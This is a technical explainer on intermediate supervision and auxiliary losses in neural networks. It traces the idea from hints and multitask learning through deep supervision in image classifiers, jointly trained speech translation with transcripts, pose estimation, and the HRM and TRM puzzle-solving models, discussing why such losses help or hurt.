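# Intermediate supervision and auxiliary losses: training end to end while keeping supervised intermediate outputs

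## What is intermediate supervision, and how does it combine a pipeline with an end-to-end network?

Intermediate supervision is a method of training a neural network to make another prediction in addition to its final output, with errors in both penalized during training. The other prediction is usually one that a person can read. For example, a speech translation system may learn to transcribe speech as well as translate it, and a driving system may learn to mark other cars as well as steer. The method combines two older ways of building such systems, the pipeline and the end-to-end network.

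A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. During training, a loss function compares the output with the correct answer and returns one number, which is larger for worse answers. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change with a slight change in each weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer back to the first, and training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A loss therefore trains only the weights used to compute the output being compared.

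A pipeline can translate spoken Spanish into written English in two stages: a speech recognizer produces a Spanish transcript, and a text translator turns the transcript into English. Separate teams can build the stages on separate data, and anyone can inspect the transcript. Driving software is often divided in a similar way, into modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes. The drawbacks of pipelines are well known in speech translation. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) points out that the recognizer produces only one transcript, so its mistakes carry through to the English. The two stages are also trained on different kinds of text, and the recognizer's unpunctuated output may suit the translator badly. Anything the transcript omits, such as tone of voice,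 never reaches the translator.

An end-to-end network has no separate stages. For speech translation, it takes in audio and outputs English, and training adjusts every weight to reduce errors in the English. Weiss, Chorowski and colleagues built one for Spanish telephone calls in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech* (2017) and compared it with a pipeline trained on the same 163 hours of speech. The pipeline scored 45.5 BLEU (a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations) and the single network scored 47.3. The network doesn't produce a Spanish transcript. Its encoder turns the audio into vectors, and its decoder turns the vectors into English. Weiss and colleagues then added a second decoder that turns the vectors into Spanish words and trained all the parts together, and the score rose to 48.7.

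The shared corpus somewhat favors the single network, because a pipeline could also train on separate collections of transcribed speech and translated text. These are plentiful, while recordings paired with translations are scarce, so Sperber and Paulik judged in 2020 that purely end-to-end systems often could not compete with pipelines. Adding a transcript loss is one way to let an end-to-end network use the plentiful data.

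### The training objective

Nearly all such designs minimize a sum of this form:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \sum_k \lambda_k L_k$$

The main loss, $L_{\text{main}}$, penalizes errors in the output the system is built to produce, here the English translation. Each auxiliary loss, $L_k$, penalizes errors in some other output, and the weight $\lambda_k$ sets how much that loss counts. An auxiliary head, a small network attached to a hidden layer, produces that other output. The system of Weiss and colleagues has one auxiliary loss, on the Spanish transcript, and the added decoder is its auxiliary head.

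The encoder feeds both decoders, which makes it the shared trunk, and its weights $\theta_{\text{trunk}}$ receive both training signals:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{trunk}}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{trunk}}} + \lambda \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{transcript}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{trunk}}}$$

Only the main loss trains the translation decoder, and only the transcript loss trains the transcript decoder. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar split within a deep network. If an auxiliary loss is attached to layer $K$, both losses train layers 1 to $K$, and only the main loss trains the layers above $K$. When the transcript feeds the translation decoder, the main loss also trains the transcript decoder, unless something blocks its gradient. A stop-gradient blocks it deliberately, passing values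 forward but no training signal back. Converting the transcript to text also blocks the gradient, as a side effect, because backpropagation needs quantities that vary smoothly and the choice of a word is discrete.

The share of training steps given to each task can set the weight of its loss, without an explicit multiplier. Weiss and colleagues used 75% of training steps for translation and the rest for transcription, which on average weights the transcription loss at about a third of the translation loss.

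A toy network from Li, Zia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, shows how a second penalty can improve the first output. The network computes $y = \sigma(w_2\,\sigma(w_1 x + b_1) + b_2)$, where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the true weights are $w_1 = 3$, $b_1 = -2$, $w_2 = 1$, $b_2 = -7$, and the training data consist of $x = 1, 2, 3$, for which the correct answer is always 0. A wrong network with $w_1 = 1$, $b_1 = -1$, $w_2 = 3$, $b_2 = -10$ also answers 0 each time. It fails at $x = 4$, where it still gives 0 and the truth is 3. The final answers in the training data cannot separate the two networks, but the hidden values can: they are 1, 4 and 7 in the true network and 0, 1 and 2 in the wrong one. A loss on the hidden value therefore eliminates the wrong solution. (The paper prints hidden labels of 0, 0 and 1, which do not match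 its own weights; the argument survives the correction.)

### Three ways to wire the transcript

The objective specifies what the network must predict, but not what happens to the prediction afterwards. $X$ denotes the audio, $S$ the transcript and $T$ the translation.

| Wiring | What the translation stage receives | Model of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Side head | the encoded audio | $P(T \mid X)$ |
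| Intermediate output with a bypass | the transcript and the encoded audio | $P(T \mid S, X)$ |
| Bottleneck | the transcript alone | $P(T \mid S)$ |

If the transcript decoder is a side head, an engineer could delete it after training without changing the translations. We can therefore conclude from the transcript that the encoded audio holds enough information to recover those words, but not that the translation decoder used that information. Similarly, *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) recovers transcript-like text from the middle layers of speech models, which establishes that the information is accessible there but leaves open whether the models use it.

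The two outputs can disagree. *Consistent Transcription and Translation of Speech* (Sperber, Setiawan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the transcript correctly has "replay" but the independently generated German translation has *ersetzen*, "replace". The English words sound alike, and a user who knows only one of the languages could not notice the mismatch. Human raters scored how well transcripts matched translations on a scale from 1 to 4. A side-head model averaged 2.72, a conventional pipeline 3.12, a model with a bypass 3.19 and human-made pairs 3.59. These ratings measure agreement, which does not show that one output depends on the other, since two outputs can also agree because both are right.

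A bypass is any route from the input to the final output that skips the intermediate output. *Kraken* (2026), a speech-to-speech translator built on a language model, writes a transcript, then a translated text, then the target speech. It has a bypass because every step also has access to the source audio. A diagram of such a system doesn't show how much the final output depends on the transcript, since the model may have learned to rely on the text, the audio or some mixture of the two.

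An intermediate output is faithful when the final output depends on it in the way its stated meaning suggests. This can be tested by replacing the intermediate output with a chosen value and observing how the final output changes. If a transcript is faithful, changing "replay" to "replace" in it should change the German verb to match and leave the rest of the translation the same. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) added noise to the transcripts of speech models that write a transcript first and then translate. Translation quality fell at almost the same rate as in a pipeline, which suggests that the models made little use of their direct access to the audio. The architecture alone could not have shown this.

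When the transcript is a bottleneck, the audio can affect the translation only by changing the transcript. A reader of the transcript therefore sees everything the second stage had to work with, including any errors. The drawback is that the second stage loses information that text leaves out. Sperber and Paulik give the example "this is my niece, Lucy", in which intonation alone can reveal whether the speaker is introducing Lucy or talking to her. Japanese needs a different sentence for each.

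How strict the pipeline is depends on what passes from one stage to the next. *Tied Multitask Learning for Neural Speech Translation* (Anastasopoulos and Chiang, 2018) uses the word "cascade", which usually means separately run stages, for a jointly trained model whose translation decoder takes input only from the transcript decoder. That input is the transcript decoder's hidden states rather than its text, and these vectors can carry information that the printed transcript lacks, such as intonation or uncertainty between two similar words. Leakage is information in the values of an intermediate output beyond what its label means. Sperber and Paulik list this property among the advantages of hidden states because it prevents information loss. Leakage helps accuracy, but it is a defect for a person who relies on the transcript, and it is also a problem in concept bottleneck models, which are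 image classifiers that compute their answer from named attributes.

Anastasopoulos and Chiang's accuracy results favor passing the transcript decoder's states to the translation decoder. With 20 hours of Spanish telephone speech, a direct model scored 21.6 character-level BLEU and a side-head model scored 26.0. A model that used only the transcript decoder's states scored 26.8, and their "triangle" model, which adds a direct link to the encoded audio, scored 28.6. The direct link did not help on two much smaller corpora, of Mboshi and Ainu speech, where the basic triangle scored slightly lower than the version without the link.

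### Deep supervision and multitask learning

Deep supervision and multitask learning use the same objective. Deep supervision usually adds a loss for the final target at an earlier layer, so a layer halfway through an image classifier is also trained to predict the object's class. GoogLeNet (2014) had two such early classifiers. Multitask learning trains shared layers on different targets, as when one encoder is used to produce both a transcript and a translation.

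Papers differ on where to draw the line between multitask learning and deep supervision, but the disagreement is about names, since one formula covers every case. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) counts almost any training with more than one loss as multitask learning. The 2018 paper by Li and colleagues starts from a general scheme in which the designer chooses which layer each target supervises. A single target gives ordinary training, several targets at the last hidden layer give multitask learning, and one label repeated at every layer gives Deeply Supervised Nets, an image-classification method from 2015. The 2022 review by Li and colleagues excludes multitask networks from deep supervision, including one that predicts both the category and the calories of a meal from a photograph.

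A more substantial difference is what makes a target intermediate. In the 2018 scheme, the final answer must determine the intermediate target, as a fine-grained label determines a coarse one. A Spanish transcript is intermediate only because of its place in the pipeline. The English translation doesn't determine it, since several Spanish sentences can share one translation.

### Hints and the first multitask networks

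The weighted sum of losses is older than deep learning. In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) defined a hint as a known property of the target function. If the function is odd, for instance, then $f(-x) = -f(x)$, and a network $g$ that violates this has an error of $(g(x) + g(-x))^2$. Training minimizes $\sum_m \alpha_m E_m$, where $E_m$ is the average error on hint $m$ and the ordinary training examples count as hint zero. Abu-Mostafa called the choice of weights "usually crucial" and showed that presenting more examples of a hint could replace giving it a larger weight. Weiss and colleagues later used training steps in a similar way.

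Hints of this kind constrain the main output. The use of extra outputs came from a related line of work, which Caruana (1993) named in *Multitask Learning*. What Abu-Mostafa called catalytic hints combine the two approaches by requiring the network to explicitly predict a feature that is useful to the main task. In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana treats this as the simplest case of "eavesdropping", in which one task benefits from a hidden feature that another task made easy to learn.

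Caruana (1997), *Multitask Learning*, gives the fullest account of the method. In one experiment, a small network steered along simulated roads using a single line of 32 pixels as input. Adding eight outputs, such as the positions of the road's edges and center line, reduced the steering error to 0.058, from 0.069 for the best single-task network. Randomly shuffling the extra labels among the training images, which kept their distribution but broke their connection with the road, removed the advantage. That result and comparisons across network sizes make it unlikely that the gain came from added noise or a change in capacity.

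In another experiment, a network ranked pneumonia patients by risk using measurements taken before hospital admission. Thirty-five laboratory results were available only after admission, so the network was trained to predict them as extra outputs instead of using them as inputs. Among the 30% of patients ranked safest, the death rate was 1.97% with the extra outputs, compared with 2.10% without them. Caruana expected users to ignore the predicted laboratory values.

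### Better training and legibility

Caruana claims only that auxiliary losses improve training, and expressly sets aside whether people can understand what the network learns. One can check the claim by training with and without the auxiliary loss and comparing errors on the main task. The gain is not guaranteed. Caruana advised testing the method on each new problem, and *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a paper on predicting online purchases, still finds no general way to choose auxiliary tasks without risking negative transfer, a loss of accuracy on the main task.

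Legibility means that a person can read the intermediate output and learn what the final output is based on. A side head can provide the full training benefit without providing any legibility. Sperber and colleagues describe a conversation through a translation device where the speaker checks the transcript and the listener sees only the translation. If the transcript contains "replay" but the translation uses the word for "replace", the speaker approves a message that the listener never received.

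## Why does a loss on a hidden layer help the final task?

Some image classifiers are trained with an extra classifier attached to a middle layer. It predicts the same label as the final classifier, and engineers usually delete it after training, so any benefit must come from its loss's effect on the layers below it. Researchers have offered three explanations for why an auxiliary loss helps. It may give those layers a shorter gradient path, it may act as a regularizer, or, when its labels differ from the final ones, it may provide information that the final labels lack.

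A loss on a hidden layer could help the final task by shortening the gradient path, by regularizing the network, or by adding the information in its labels. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the shorter gradient path helps, the network should learn faster from the start and fit its training data better. If the loss acts as a regularizer, constraining training so that the network does better on new data, test error should fall while training error stays about the same or even rises. If the information in the labels helps, the gain should depend on which labels the head attached to the hidden layer predicts. One head could help in all three ways.

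### A shorter path for the gradient

Backpropagation finds the gradient at an early layer by multiplying together one factor for each layer the signal crosses. Suppose every layer halves the gradient. In a 20-layer network, layer 1 then receives $0.5^{19}$, or about 0.000002, of the signal at layer 20. A signal from a head at layer 5 crosses only four layers, so $0.5^4$, or about 0.06, of it reaches layer 1. If the two signals start out equal and the auxiliary loss has a weight of 0.3, the head contributes almost 10,000 times as much at layer 1 as the main loss does. Factors above 1 cause the opposite problem. At 1.5 per layer, the gradient grows more than 2,000-fold over the same 19 layers. In a real network the factors are matrices and differ from layer to layer, but their product can vanish or explode in the same way.

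This worry was one reason GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, had two early classifiers. GoogLeNet won the 2014 classification contest on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) attached a small classifier to each of two middle layers, trained both to predict the same 1,000 categories and gave each loss a weight of 0.3. They discarded these classifiers after training. They expected them to strengthen the gradient, provide regularization and make the lower layers better at telling classes apart. Shallower networks already did well on ImageNet, so they reasoned that the middle layers of a deep network should hold features good enough to classify with.

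The winning entry, a set of seven networks, had the right category among its five best guesses for all but 6.67% of images. That error rate doesn't measure how much the heads contributed. The team later ran control experiments and found that the heads had an effect of only about 0.5%, and that one head had the same effect as two.

GoogLeNet's designers gave no rule for where a head should go. In *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015) based a rule on the gradient explanation. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across an image) for 10 to 50 steps using only the main loss, then measured the mean gradient at each layer. They attached a head where it fell below $10^{-7}$, which was after the fourth layer. The head visibly enlarged the gradients there. With the head, the network's first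 guess was wrong for 33.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 34.7% for the same architecture without it, and training took about five days instead of six.

The two networks also differed in their starting weights. Wang and colleagues initialized the one without a head with weights from a trained five-layer network, which was then a common way to get deep networks to train at all. The experiment therefore compares two remedies for the same difficulty, and deep supervision took less work and performed slightly better. They also trained a 13-layer network with heads after layers 4, 7 and 10, which lowered the error to 31.8%. They did not train a version without heads for comparison, because they considered the choice of starting weights for such a deep network an open problem.

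Engineers soon had more direct remedies. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values across a batch of training examples to a standard mean and spread, which keeps signals from shrinking from layer to layer. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x + F(x)$ and its derivative is $1 + F'(x)$. If $F'(x)$ is 0.01, a plain layer multiplies the gradient by 0.01, while a residual layer multiplies it by 1.01. These methods can carry a usable gradient to the bottom of a deep network without an auxiliary head.

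A test on Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, went against the gradient explanation. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, who were by then working with batch normalization, trained the network with and without early classifiers. The two accuracy curves looked virtually identical until both networks were quite accurate. The network with early classifiers pulled ahead only near the end of training and leveled off slightly higher. Removing the lower of two early classifiers did no harm. If these classifiers worked by delivering gradient to the lowest layers, the benefit should have appeared early and the lower classifier should have mattered. The team concluded that GoogLeNet's designers, some of whom were also on this team, had probably been wrong about how the early classifiers helped.

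### Regularization

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and their colleagues proposed that the auxiliary heads act as regularizers. As evidence, they reported that the main classifier improved when the head contained batch normalization or dropout, a standard regularizer that sets a random share of values to zero during training. Batch normalization raised the main classifier's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. This evidence is indirect because batch normalization also makes networks easier to train.

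A comparison of training and test error is more direct, and Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, provide one. They attached a classifier to every hidden layer, each with its own "companion" loss for the final label. In simplified form, their objective is

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \sum_m \alpha_m \, [\ell_m - \gamma]_+$$

where $\ell_m$ is the companion loss at layer $m$, including a penalty on large classifier weights, $\alpha_m$ is its weight, and $[z]_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Once a companion loss falls below the threshold $\gamma$, its term disappears and no longer affects the layers below. The hidden layers thus have to classify tolerably well, but training does not push them to do so as well as possible. In some experiments, Lee and colleagues also reduced $\alpha_m$ as training went on.

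They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The network reached a training error of 0.03% both with and without companion losses, but its test error was lower with them, at 0.39% instead of 0.50%. This is the expected result if companion losses act as a regularizer. However, the difference is only 11 test images. With a different type of classifier, the test error fell from 0.56% to 0.51%, or five images. The benefit was larger when training data were scarce, which is also typical of a regularizer.

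The harder CIFAR-100 task has 100 classes of small color photographs and only 500 training images per class. Lee and colleagues' network had an error of 34.57% on this task, compared with 35.68% for an earlier network whose layer design they had borrowed.

The same paper also has evidence for the gradient explanation. The gradient in the first layer varied 4.55 times as much with companion losses as without them, and the network learned faster. Lee and colleagues proved that companion losses speed up convergence near a good solution if the loss is bowl-shaped there, though they call the analysis loose.

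Wang and colleagues also described their auxiliary head as regularization, although they chose where to place it by measuring gradients. They reduced the weight of its loss to zero during training, so the network ended up minimizing only the main loss, and the head could affect only which solution training reached. This is consistent with regularization, but also with the head merely helping the early layers start learning.

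In their retrospective talk *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) say that deep supervision mainly regularizes shallow networks and mainly relieves vanishing gradients in deep ones. Inception-v3 doesn't fit this division, because it belongs to a family of networks about 42 layers deep and its heads gave no advantage early in training. How well a network trains without a head fits the results better than depth does. Wang and colleagues started from small random weights that made the gradients vanish, a training problem that their head could relieve. Batch normalization and residual connections have since removed much of that problem. But the talk also cites the object detector YOLOv7 as evidence that deep supervision can still help architectures that already converge well.

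### Labels with additional information

The early classifiers in GoogLeNet and Deeply-Supervised Nets reuse the final label, so they give the network no new facts about an image, but an intermediate label with a different meaning can. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, designed a task to show how much this can matter. Each input is a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels, divided into 64 blocks. Three of the blocks contain a pentomino, a shape made of five squares, in one of two sizes and four orientations. The final label is 1 if all three shapes are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. This label supplies one bit per image and doesn't indicate where the shapes are, what kind they are, or even that shapes are relevant.

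Gülçehre and Bengio tried support vector machines, decision trees, boosting and standard deep networks, and none did better than chance on new images. They then built a network in two parts and trained the first part to identify the shape, if any, in each block. The second part learned to give the final answer from those predictions alone. The network solved the task quickly with these hints, while a network of the same structure trained without them either failed or learned much more slowly and generalized worse.

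Their hints resemble Abu-Mostafa's catalytic hints, but they trained the first part of the network on them beforehand, as in a pipeline. The result therefore shows that the labels help, but gives less evidence about whether training on both losses at once does.

Gülçehre and Bengio suspected that the difficulty came from composing two highly nonlinear steps, recognizing the shapes and comparing them. Improving one step hardly lowers the final loss while the other still performs poorly, so training can stall even though a good solution exists. They called the point where it stalls an effective local minimum, because it might be a true local minimum of the loss or a region that the training method cannot leave in reasonable time.

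Better training methods later made the hints unnecessary, as expected if training was stalling for this reason. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the pentomino task with 100% accuracy using only the final answers as labels. Their network had 98.5% fewer weights than the original. They added batch normalization, a newer nonlinear function, a newer optimizer and better starting weights, and trained on 486,000 images. Even their reproduction of the original network made progress when they trained it for more than 1,000 passes through the data. The shape labels had supplied information, but much of their benefit was in getting training past a point where the methods of the time got stuck.

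Ramapuram and Webb then made a harder puzzle, in which every symbol in an image must have a partner of the same type. On a version with eight symbols drawn from four types, a standard 34-layer residual network averaged 79% after 100 million training images. A network they designed reached 100%, again without labels for the individual symbols. They had first checked that a count of each symbol type was enough to solve the puzzle, so they put human knowledge of the intermediate step into the architecture instead of a loss.

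### Different concepts at different depths

A coarse label can help training if it supervises the right layer, even when the exact label already implies it, as "cup" implies "container". Li and colleagues, whose toy network showed how hidden labels rule out wrong solutions, found this in their 2018 paper when they trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-100, which sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups. With the exact label alone, the error was 23.31%. Adding the group label at the last layer left the error almost unchanged at 23.26%, while moving the group label to layer 16 reduced it to 22.46%.

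As a control, assigning each training image to a random group raised the error to 27.53%, so the gain does not come from adding just any second penalty. Shuffled labels in Caruana's steering experiment only removed the advantage of the extra outputs, but the random groups here did considerable harm, presumably because the network could fit them only by memorizing individual images.

Li and colleagues explain the effect of depth by counting solutions. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of networks that fit the training data and $\mathcal{F}$ the subset that also performs well on new data. If training is equally likely to arrive at any member of $\mathcal{H}$, the chance of a good result is

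$$P = \frac{\mu(\mathcal{F})}{\mu(\mathcal{H})}$$

where $\mu$ measures the size of a set. Suppose 20 out of every 100 fitting solutions are good, and the requirement to predict the group at an earlier layer eliminates 40 of the bad ones. The chance of a good result rises from 20 in 100 to 20 in 60, or from a fifth to a third. At the last layer the requirement eliminates nothing, since a network that can give the exact class needs only a small addition to convert it into a group. The assumption of equal likelihood is doubtful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because large networks often generalize well even when many bad solutions would fit their training data.

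A second experiment separates the effect of adding labels from the effect of where in the network they are placed. Li and colleagues trained networks to locate 36 points on a car, such as the corners of its windshield, in a photograph. They trained on computer-generated images, for which they could obtain any label, and tested on real ones. They used four labels, ordered from shallow to deep: the direction the car faces, which points are visible, the points' 3D positions, and their positions in the image, which were the main target. The table gives the percentage of points that each network placed close enough to their true positions in the image.

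| Training labels and their placement | Fully visible cars | Cars cut off by the image edge |
|---|---|---|
| Image positions only, at the last layer | 88.4 | 62.6 |
| All four labels, at the last layer | 90.8 | 72.6 |
| All four labels, from shallow to deep | 93.1 | 78.5 |
| All four labels, in reverse order | 30.4 | 29.7 |
| Image positions at every supervised layer | 45.2 | 48.4 |

For cars cut off by the image edge, the additional labels improved results by 10 points even when all the losses were at the last layer. These labels add information because positions in a flat image don't fully determine positions in three dimensions. Spreading the labels over different depths added another 5.9 points, which is good evidence that both the content of a label and its depth in the network matter. The ideal order isn't exact, since swapping only the visibility labels and the three-dimensional positions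 slightly improved accuracy on cars partly hidden by objects other than cars.

### Why early heads can hurt

The results in the last two rows of the table are far worse than those from training with no auxiliary loss. In both cases, an early layer had to predict something that depends on a long chain of computation. Each unit in an early convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image, which may contain an edge or some texture but not a whole car. A loss for the final answer at that layer favors features that already separate the possible answers. It can suppress details that are useless on their own but that later layers would have combined into better features. Li and colleagues similarly argue that requiring the first few layers of Deeply-Supervised Nets to solve the task restricts what the deeper layers can learn.

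The damage was smaller on car photographs from another collection, PASCAL VOC, where the network with image positions at every supervised layer scored 75.4% and the network with a single loss scored 76.7%. The network with four labels in order scored 81.8%. The problem also occurs in tasks other than locating points on cars. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) notes that simple classifiers on hidden layers can lower the accuracy of very deep image networks.

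Designers can limit the harm in several ways, such as making the head larger. Wang and colleagues found the features of early layers too noisy for a simple classifier, so they gave their head a convolutional layer and several further layers. These can turn edges and textures into evidence about classes, which leaves the trunk freer to keep its details. Designers can also limit how strongly or how long the head affects the trunk, either with a threshold, as in Deeply-Supervised Nets, or with a weight that shrinks during training. However, weighting an auxiliary loss causes other problems when its gradient conflicts with that of the main loss. Designers can also train the head on an easier label, such as a broad group.

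### Current uses in vision

Most of the later applications that Lee and colleagues listed in 2025 require more than a single label for the whole image. In segmentation, the network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a liver in a medical scan. According to the talk, deep supervision markedly improved the segmentation of livers and lung nodules in UNet++, a medical network. Attention U-Net, also a medical network, uses it to make the intermediate features at each image scale better at distinguishing classes. PSPNet, which labels the pixels of street and indoor scenes, uses an auxiliary loss to make training easier. Segmentation suits such losses because a low-resolution layer can reasonably produce a coarse version of the final map, whereas a classifier's label, such as "Siberian husky", has no coarse version for an early layer to produce. Edge detectors similarly use losses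 at several depths. Some networks for human pose estimation, including stacked hourglass networks, repeat one stage of computation and apply a loss after each repetition.

Object detectors have adapted the method further. During training, YOLOv7 uses its final head's predictions to construct labels for its auxiliary head, and makes those labels coarser than the ones for the final head. NAS-FPN has a complete set of output heads after each intermediate stage. These auxiliary heads remain in use after training because they let users stop the computation early when they need a fast answer.

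## What happens when every step of a repeated computation is graded on the same answer?

Some networks produce a complete answer and then revise it repeatedly, and the training loss compares each draft with the same correct answer. This is a form of deep supervision in which each step starts from the previous draft, the hidden state that produced it, or both. In GoogLeNet, by contrast, the early classifiers' predictions never reached the later layers. Supervising every draft became common in human pose estimation in 2016, and since 2025 it has been central to a family of very small networks that solve puzzles.

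### Successive maps of a body pose

A pose estimator locates a person's joints in a photograph. In *Convolutional Pose Machines*, Wei, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2016) built one from up to six successive stages. Each stage outputs a belief map for every body part, a grid of scores for the part being at each location. The first stage scores each location from a 160 by 160 pixel patch of a 368 by 368 image, so it often confuses an elbow with something that resembles one. The second stage takes image features and the first stage's maps as input, and it covers a wider area, so it can use a clearly visible shoulder to decide between two possible elbows.

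The objective adds up the errors of all the stages:

$$L = \sum_t \sum_p \sum_z \left( b_t^p(z) - b_*^p(z) \right)^2$$

Here $b_t^p(z)$ is the score that stage $t$ gives to part $p$ at location $z$, and $b_*^p$ is the correct map, with a smooth peak at the part's true position. The last stage's term is the main loss, and the others are auxiliary losses with a weight of 1.

Wei and colleagues trained a three-stage version in four ways. Training all stages together with a loss at each one worked better than training them together with a loss only at the end, where the early layers received almost no gradient, and better than training them one after another. Training those separately trained stages further as a single network did nearly as well, but took more iterations in total.

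*Stacked Hourglass Networks for Human Pose Estimation* (Newell, Yang and Deng, 2016) follows the same plan with a different building block, the hourglass. An hourglass shrinks the image features to a 4 by 4 grid, where a small filter can compare distant parts of the body, then expands them to 64 by 64 to predict one heatmap per joint. The full network has eight hourglasses in a row, each with its own weights and its own loss against the same correct heatmaps.

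A small convolution converts each hourglass's heatmaps back into 256 channels of features. The next hourglass's input is the sum of these converted heatmaps, the features from which the previous hourglass predicted the heatmaps, and the features that entered that previous hourglass. The second and third terms bypass the heatmaps, so later hourglasses can use information that the heatmaps don't contain.

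Adding hourglasses normally makes a network deeper, which could explain any improvement. Newell and colleagues therefore compared four networks with about the same number of layers and parameters. Splitting one large hourglass into two smaller ones helped modestly. Adding intermediate losses inside the single hourglass also helped, but the best network had two hourglasses with a loss after each. A single hourglass has no good place for an intermediate prediction because information about the whole body is available mainly at low resolution. By the time the network has expanded that information into a precise map, no later layers remain to revise the whole pose.

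All four networks used batch normalization and residual connections, so weak gradients in the early layers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the comparison appears to add the intermediate loss and the reinserted heatmaps at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Dividing the same number of layers among more hourglasses mainly improved the early predictions. Final accuracy on difficult joints rose from 87.4% with two hourglasses to 87.8% with four and 88.1% with eight, while accuracy halfway through the network rose from 84.6% to 86.5% and 87.1%. The eight-hourglass network came within 0.3 points of the two-hourglass network's final accuracy after half as many layers. Its later predictions corrected errors such as swapping a runner's left and right legs. In one photograph, the second hourglass marked the visible wrists, while the eighth instead predicted a plausible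 position for a hidden wrist.

### A training loop with detached steps

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) reuses the same weights for every draft. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained it on mazes, on Sudoku puzzles and on ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule that the solver must apply to a new grid. For each puzzle, training runs as follows:

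1. Start with the puzzle $x$ and a fixed initial state $z^0$.
2. Run the network once to get a new state $z^m$ and a complete answer $\hat{y}^m$.
3. Compute the loss between $\hat{y}^m$ and the correct solution $y$, and adjust the weights.
4. Apply a stop-gradient to $z^m$.
5. Return to step 2 with the same puzzle and the carried state, for up to 16 passes.

In symbols, with $\text{sg}$ for the stop-gradient,

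$$(z^m, \hat{y}^m) = f_\theta(\text{sg}(z^{m-1}), x), \qquad L^m = \text{Loss}(\hat{y}^m, y)$$

In an hourglass network, the loss on the last draft also trains the first hourglass. HRM blocks gradients between passes, so the loss on draft 5 does not train the computation that produced the state after draft 4. Training therefore rewards each pass for answering as well as possible from the state it receives, but not directly for leaving a useful state for the next pass. Blocking gradients saves memory because training has to store the intermediate values of only one pass at a time. Methods that train each layer on its own local loss block gradients for similar reasons.

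An auxiliary head also learns to predict whether the current answer is correct. During training, its output determines when the network moves on to a new puzzle. On hard Sudokus, this happens after fewer than two passes on average. During testing, the network runs all 16 passes.

Each HRM pass contains a smaller loop. A "low-level" module updates its state twice, then a "high-level" module updates once, and the sequence repeats. That makes six module runs of four layers each, so 16 passes amount to 384 layers. Only the last run of each module receives a gradient. Wang, Li and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that the state settles at a fixed point $z^* = F(z^*)$, where another update changes nothing. The exact gradient is then

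$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

where $J$ measures how the updated state responds to a small change in the current one. Replacing $(I - J)^{-1}$ with the identity $I$ leaves the gradient of a single update.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objected that four module runs are too few for the state to settle, and introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which doesn't assume that it settles. TRM has a single two-layer network and two states. The state $y$ encodes the current answer, and $z$ holds everything else the network carries forward. One round updates $z$ several times from the puzzle, the answer and its own previous value, and then updates $y$ from $z$. Each pass has three rounds, and backpropagation covers all of the last one. On Sudoku, backpropagating through a full round was enough on its own to raise accuracy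 from 56.5% to 87.4%. TRM keeps the stop-gradient between passes.

HRM has 27 million parameters and TRM has 5 to 7 million, and their 2025 scores were striking for networks of this size. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles with only 1,000 for training, HRM solved 55.0% and TRM 87.4%. The language models that Wang, Li and colleagues tested, including o3-mini-high, solved none. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, HRM scored 40.3% and TRM 44.6%, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high and 66.7% for Grok 4, a far larger model. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards.

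### Which part produces the accuracy?

HRM's training loop matters more than the two-speed hierarchy its designers emphasized. In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* replaced HRM's modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM's score. Allowing a second pass during training added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Jolicoeur-Martineau summarizes the analysis as showing that repeated supervised passes raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the recursion inside each pass raised it from 35.7% to 39.0%.

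ARC Prize found that most of the benefit of repeated passes comes from using them in training rather than from revising answers at test time. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Its first answer was already good, and revising it added comparatively little. One plausible reason is that the carried states make the network solve the same puzzle from many starting points, which makes memorizing harder.

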